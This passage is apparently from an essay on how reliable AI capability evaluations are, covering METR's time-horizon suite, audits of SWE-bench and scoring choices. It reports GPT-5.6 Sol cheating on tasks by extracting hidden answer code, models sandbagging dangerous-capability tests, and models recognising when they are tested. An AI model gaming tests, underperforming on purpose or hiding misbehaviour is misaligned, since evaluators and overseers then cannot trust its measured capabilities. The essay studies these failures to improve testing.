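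A workable compromise is to presume a model has the capability only if three conditions hold. First, the danger should have a stated threat model and an agreed definition (level 2), so that the presumption does not extend to every conceivable harm. Second, the model should have come close on a simpler test, such as a question set. Third, the harm should be much greater than the burden of the safeguards. Help with biological weapons from a model like Opus 4 met all three. The presumption matters most for models that people can download, since nobody can recall them.

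When the potential harm is less severe, or the safeguards would block a great deal of legitimate work, it is often better to wait before adding them, provided the company can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it quickly. Either way, the company should state in advance what evidence would reverse its decision and when it will next review it. Anthropic described its safeguards for Opus 4 as provisional, but without a review date, both provisional safeguards and decisions to wait can easily become permanent.

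## How readiness ratings mislead, and why they fall

Ratings, like safeguards, need review dates, because a test can drop a level even if nobody changes it. METR's time-horizon suite is a clear example. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time each task takes a human expert. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and METR can estimate it accurately only if the suite has many shorter and longer tasks, including hard ones that the model fails.

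In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five are 16 hours or longer, so one extra success raises the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR later warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

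A confidence interval that widens as models improve is the sign of this failure. Kwa placed an improved version of METR's suite at level 5, but the January suite belongs at level 4 because it lacks a superhuman range, even if every task in it is sound. The lower rating does not affect METR's measurements of weaker models, and a rater can make this clear by writing a range beside the level, such as "for horizons up to 16 hours".

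METR revised its task suite in November 2026. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. If horizons double every four months, making a suite's tasks four times as long keeps it useful for only eight more months.

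Evidence from outside a test can also lower its rating. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. He cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed, including that a program can score every task, no other agents take part, and resources are rarely scarce. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI's horizon on real research tasks is far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

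Naam's evidence is stronger because it compares the benchmark with actual work. It is not conclusive, since staff may give AI harder assignments as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Raters who promoted METR's suite as a predictor of real research should now demote it, but those who rated it only as a test of self-contained software tasks have no reason to.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

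METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

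| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

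The right rule depends on the threat model. Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether the model can do software work as instructed. If the concern is hacking, some of it might count as success, since getting around a restriction is part of the skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks, and the interval then stretched to more than five years of full-time work. Testers should choose the rule before the test and report the results under the other rules too.

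METR still had to reach a conclusion, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. So one of the most quantitative methods in the field ended in a judgement. The judgement was reasonable, but relying on the trend meant assuming that this model followed it, and safety testers particularly need to catch models that break the trend.

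METR's November update deliberately relies on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. A program cannot easily check whether a new evaluation is useful. A rater who treats automatic scoring as a sign of maturity would therefore mark METR down for making its tests more realistic.

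### Faults that auditors find late

OpenAI's 2026 audits of two coding benchmarks show how a trusted measure can lose that trust. Both benchmarks test ordinary programming, not dangerous capabilities, though OpenAI says its evaluation results inform its safety decisions.

In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and hidden tests check each fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found at least 59.4% of the 138 flawed. Some of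 the hidden tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set if the other 362 are sound. That share helps explain why the faults were found so late. If 16 of every 100 problems are impossible, they account for 16 of the 80 failures of a model that scores 20%, but 16 of the 19 failures of a model that scores 81%. The engineers who reviewed the problems in 2024 couldn't have seen this pattern because they had no model that was good enough.

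Flawed tests lower scores, but OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Every leading model it checked could reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The two errors work in opposite directions and probably affect some models more than others, so adding a fixed amount to the old scores would not correct them.

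In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but by July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1%). The top score had reached 80.3%, although a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 73%. Some successes must therefore have come from tests that accept incomplete fixes, from good guesses, or from earlier exposure to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

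A rater can suspect such faults when several strong models keep failing the same tasks, or when a model passes a task whose instructions leave out something it needed to know. Test makers can audit again whenever the top score has risen a long way, and write new tasks privately instead of collecting them from public sources. OpenAI adds that AI models now make such audits much cheaper, though its human reviewers still found more broken tasks than its agents did.

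These audits are evidence against any scale that treats validation as a one-time check. In 2024, a rater could have cited three expert reviews of every problem in SWE-bench Verified as validation. Publishing a level can still be defended because it gives people a place to record a demotion, whereas old scores keep circulating without a warning.

### Models that hold back or recognise a test

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating could make its score too high, whereas deliberate underperformance makes a model's score too low. This is easier for a model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested. A model without this awareness would have to hold back in ordinary use too, and its users would notice. Awareness does not prove that a model is holding back, since it may recognise a test and still do its best.

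Testers have seen signs of both. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes work by Apollo Research in which language models strategically underperformed on dangerous-capability evaluations. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. These findings show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it distorts ordinary evaluation results.

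Running the same test more times does not remove this bias. Suppose a model can complete a task 60% of the time, but recognises the test in half its attempts and fails those on purpose. Its measured success rate will be about 30%, however often the testers run it.

| Attempts | Successes | 95% confidence interval | Includes the true 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% | Yes |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 40% | No |
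| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% | No |

If a test is biased, running it more times can make testers confident in the wrong answer. The confidence interval after ten attempts may still be wide enough to include the right answer, while the interval after a thousand excludes it. A scale that rewards narrow confidence intervals would rate the thousand attempts higher.

A model may be underperforming if it does much worse on a dangerous task than on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, or if its score jumps after a little further training. Such training is also the main fix, but it needs examples of good performance, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. It therefore works best on capabilities that people already have. For instance, testers can supply examples for known kinds of software flaw, but not for kinds that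 no human has discovered.

A model's clean record can also be ambiguous. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misconduct partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected it and reported it to METR. If later models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more concerned, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says deep access to a company's internal systems would help resolve this ambiguity, but testers do not get that access in an ordinary evaluation before release.

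The upper levels of Kwa's draft require checks for models that manipulate their scores, so a rating below level 7 implies that the test may not have passed such checks. Readers who don't know what the levels mean will miss this warning, so a report that gives a level should also state whether anyone checked for underperformance.

### Tests that trail behind the models

Even with an honest model and sound tasks, a test shows only the least that a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testers cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities as long as they infer them from behaviour.

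Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. Testers do not need to know everything a model could do if they can get more out of it than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, but that current evaluations fall short and that it becomes much harder once attackers can download or steal the model. A rating for ruling out misuse should therefore specify the type of attacker, since a test that can rule out misuse by amateurs may not rule out misuse by a state.

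Bova and colleagues turned the idea of a lower bound into a mathematical model. They place every test on a single line, in order of how severe a danger it can detect. An AI system has a true danger level somewhere on that line. It fails every test above its level, and testers detect what it can do below that level at some rate. Their estimate is the highest level they have detected, so it can never exceed the true one. If the detection rate is a constant *k*, and the true level *y* has passed a danger threshold *T*, then

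chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − e<sup>−k(y − T)</sup>

The chance grows as testing improves (a higher *k*) and as the system moves further past the threshold. On average, the estimate is about 1/*k* below the true level. This bias is negative by Bova and colleagues' own definition (the estimate minus the true level), though they call it positive.

In their examples, the line runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The table applies their formula to a system that has reached level 10.

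| Detection rate | Chance that testers never detected the crossing | Average underestimate at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 2.0 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 4.6 |

A team with excellent tests up to level 6 and very few beyond it ends up with a worse estimate than a team with mediocre tests throughout. But until the system reached level 6, the first team's estimates were off by only about 0.5, so it would have received a high rating just before they went wrong. METR's suite in early 2026 had a similar distribution, with many tasks under eight hours and very few above 16 hours.

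The model also assumes that a test gives the same result each time, so repeating an old one adds nothing, and only tests near or above the last estimate can improve it. Bova and colleagues warn that if testers concentrate on dangers close to what current systems can do, the underestimate grows as progress continues. If they concentrate on dangers well above the threshold, they miss systems approaching it. With a rate of only 0.1 below level 6, they would on average place a level 5 system at about level 1. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore divide their effort between the two.

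According to Bova and colleagues, competition makes the gap worse. Companies hurry to release products and spend less on new tests. The early tests keep working for a while, so the estimates look sound until systems become too capable for those tests.

The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions are strong. The model ranks dangers on a single scale, which real dangers do not fit: a system with moderate skill at several things may be more dangerous than one that excels at a single thing. The model also assumes there are no false alarms, though leaked answers and cheating can both cause them. Nobody has yet worked out detection rates for a real set of evaluations, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge would be difficult. Their model can help someone decide where to add tests, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely a company is to have missed a dangerous capability.

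Some companies try to allow for the delay by testing for precursors, which are milder capabilities that should appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous capability may follow its precursor before the next test, or that a single advance may produce both at once. The objection is strongest for sudden changes, such as a new way of eliciting a model's abilities. For gradual progress, more frequent testing shortens the delay, and a rating could state how much progress the test allows for before someone must rerun it.

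### Threats nobody listed

A test can keep its readiness rating indefinitely even if the worst danger comes from something nobody thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people have missed. They expect the problem to grow if AI automates AI research, because human evaluators may no longer understand the work well enough to know what to look for.

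In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured a simpler kind of gap, in which a regulator has named a danger but popular benchmarks barely cover it. They had a language model match each of 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They first compared the model's labels with experts' labels on 597 questions and found an agreement (kappa) of 0.75 for capabilities.

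| Risk named in the Code | Questions with some relevance | Questions on the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 1.7% | 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

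The 88.2% is misleading because most of those questions test whether a model gets facts wrong or shows social bias, which has little to do with manipulating people. Even the 0.4% for loss of control is too high, because nearly all of those questions concern alignment with human values, and most of them test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

The choice of benchmarks also exaggerates the gap. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which bear on automated AI research, and specialised biology tests, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use one from SecureBio. They also left out confidential evaluations. They say they wanted to examine the evidence companies most commonly publish. Percentages are a poor measure of coverage anyway. The Virology Capabilities Test would make up less than 0.2% of this collection, yet it reveals more about biological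 risk than thousands of general-knowledge questions. The study supports its narrower conclusion that these popular benchmarks cannot show compliance with the Code by themselves, but it does not show that nobody tests for these dangers.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 specialised safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their makers had defined in advance, while just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones.

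Testers usually discover that they have overlooked a threat when an incident or a surprising test result fits none of the existing threat models. By then it may be too late to prevent harm. They can reduce the risk of overlooking threats by setting aside time for open-ended exploration and publishing a list of what they did not test.

A maturity scale can reveal gaps in testing or hide them. If a company publishes levels only for the tests it has, readers see respectable numbers and no gaps. Kwa's draft partly avoids this because it starts from a list of properties, including misaligned goals, for which no benchmark exists. The list still omits whatever Kwa did not think of, but other people can add to it more easily than they can notice a missing test.

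### Errors in using the scale

People also misuse sound scales, most simply by averaging the levels. Suppose a government has one test for each of four dangerous capabilities and rates all four tests at level 4. A year later three have reached level 5, and an audit has lowered the biological test to level 3. The average has risen from 4 to 4.5, so the programme appears to have improved, although the government can no longer rely on one of its tests. A count of tests at level 4 or above would have shown the loss by falling from four to three.

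Multiplying a readiness level by a severity score to decide which test to improve first is no better than taking an average, because both results depend on arbitrary numbering. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinctions. Levels still support any statement about order, such as which test is the least developed or how many have reached the level that a policy requires.

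A subtler mistake is to treat all expert judgement as inferior because it sits at the bottom of the scale. Experts did badly at forecasting Active Site's trial, but METR's staff needed judgement to interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's results, and OpenAI's engineers needed it to find faults in automatic scoring. The staff and engineers had something to examine, such as a record of the model's attempts or the code of a test, while the virologists who overestimated the novices had to predict what would happen.

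The scale's lowest level is defined as opinion with no test behind it, so the scale does not rank careful marking by a person below marking by a program. But a reader who sees only "expert judgement" in a report may not distinguish untested opinion from a person's marking of test results, so raters should say what the experts examined.

The last error is building a test in order to earn a level. Yu and colleagues link this kind of gaming to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A team that wants to reach level 4 quickly could write a few hundred multiple-choice questions, although a small trial with real people would be more informative. This incentive favours tasks that a program can score, and Naam argues that such pressure has already biased AI benchmarks away from messy, real work. If a test rose quickly through the levels but its results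 have never changed anyone's decision, it may have been built to earn a level.

Working towards a level is harmless when the condition for it is worth meeting. If a team documents its methods only to reach level 5, outsiders can still use the documents to find its mistakes. The danger is in conditions that a team can meet without improving its evaluation, such as a condition that only requires that a benchmark exists. Funders can guard against this by paying for evidence about a specific decision instead of for a level, and by having someone outside the team assign the rating.
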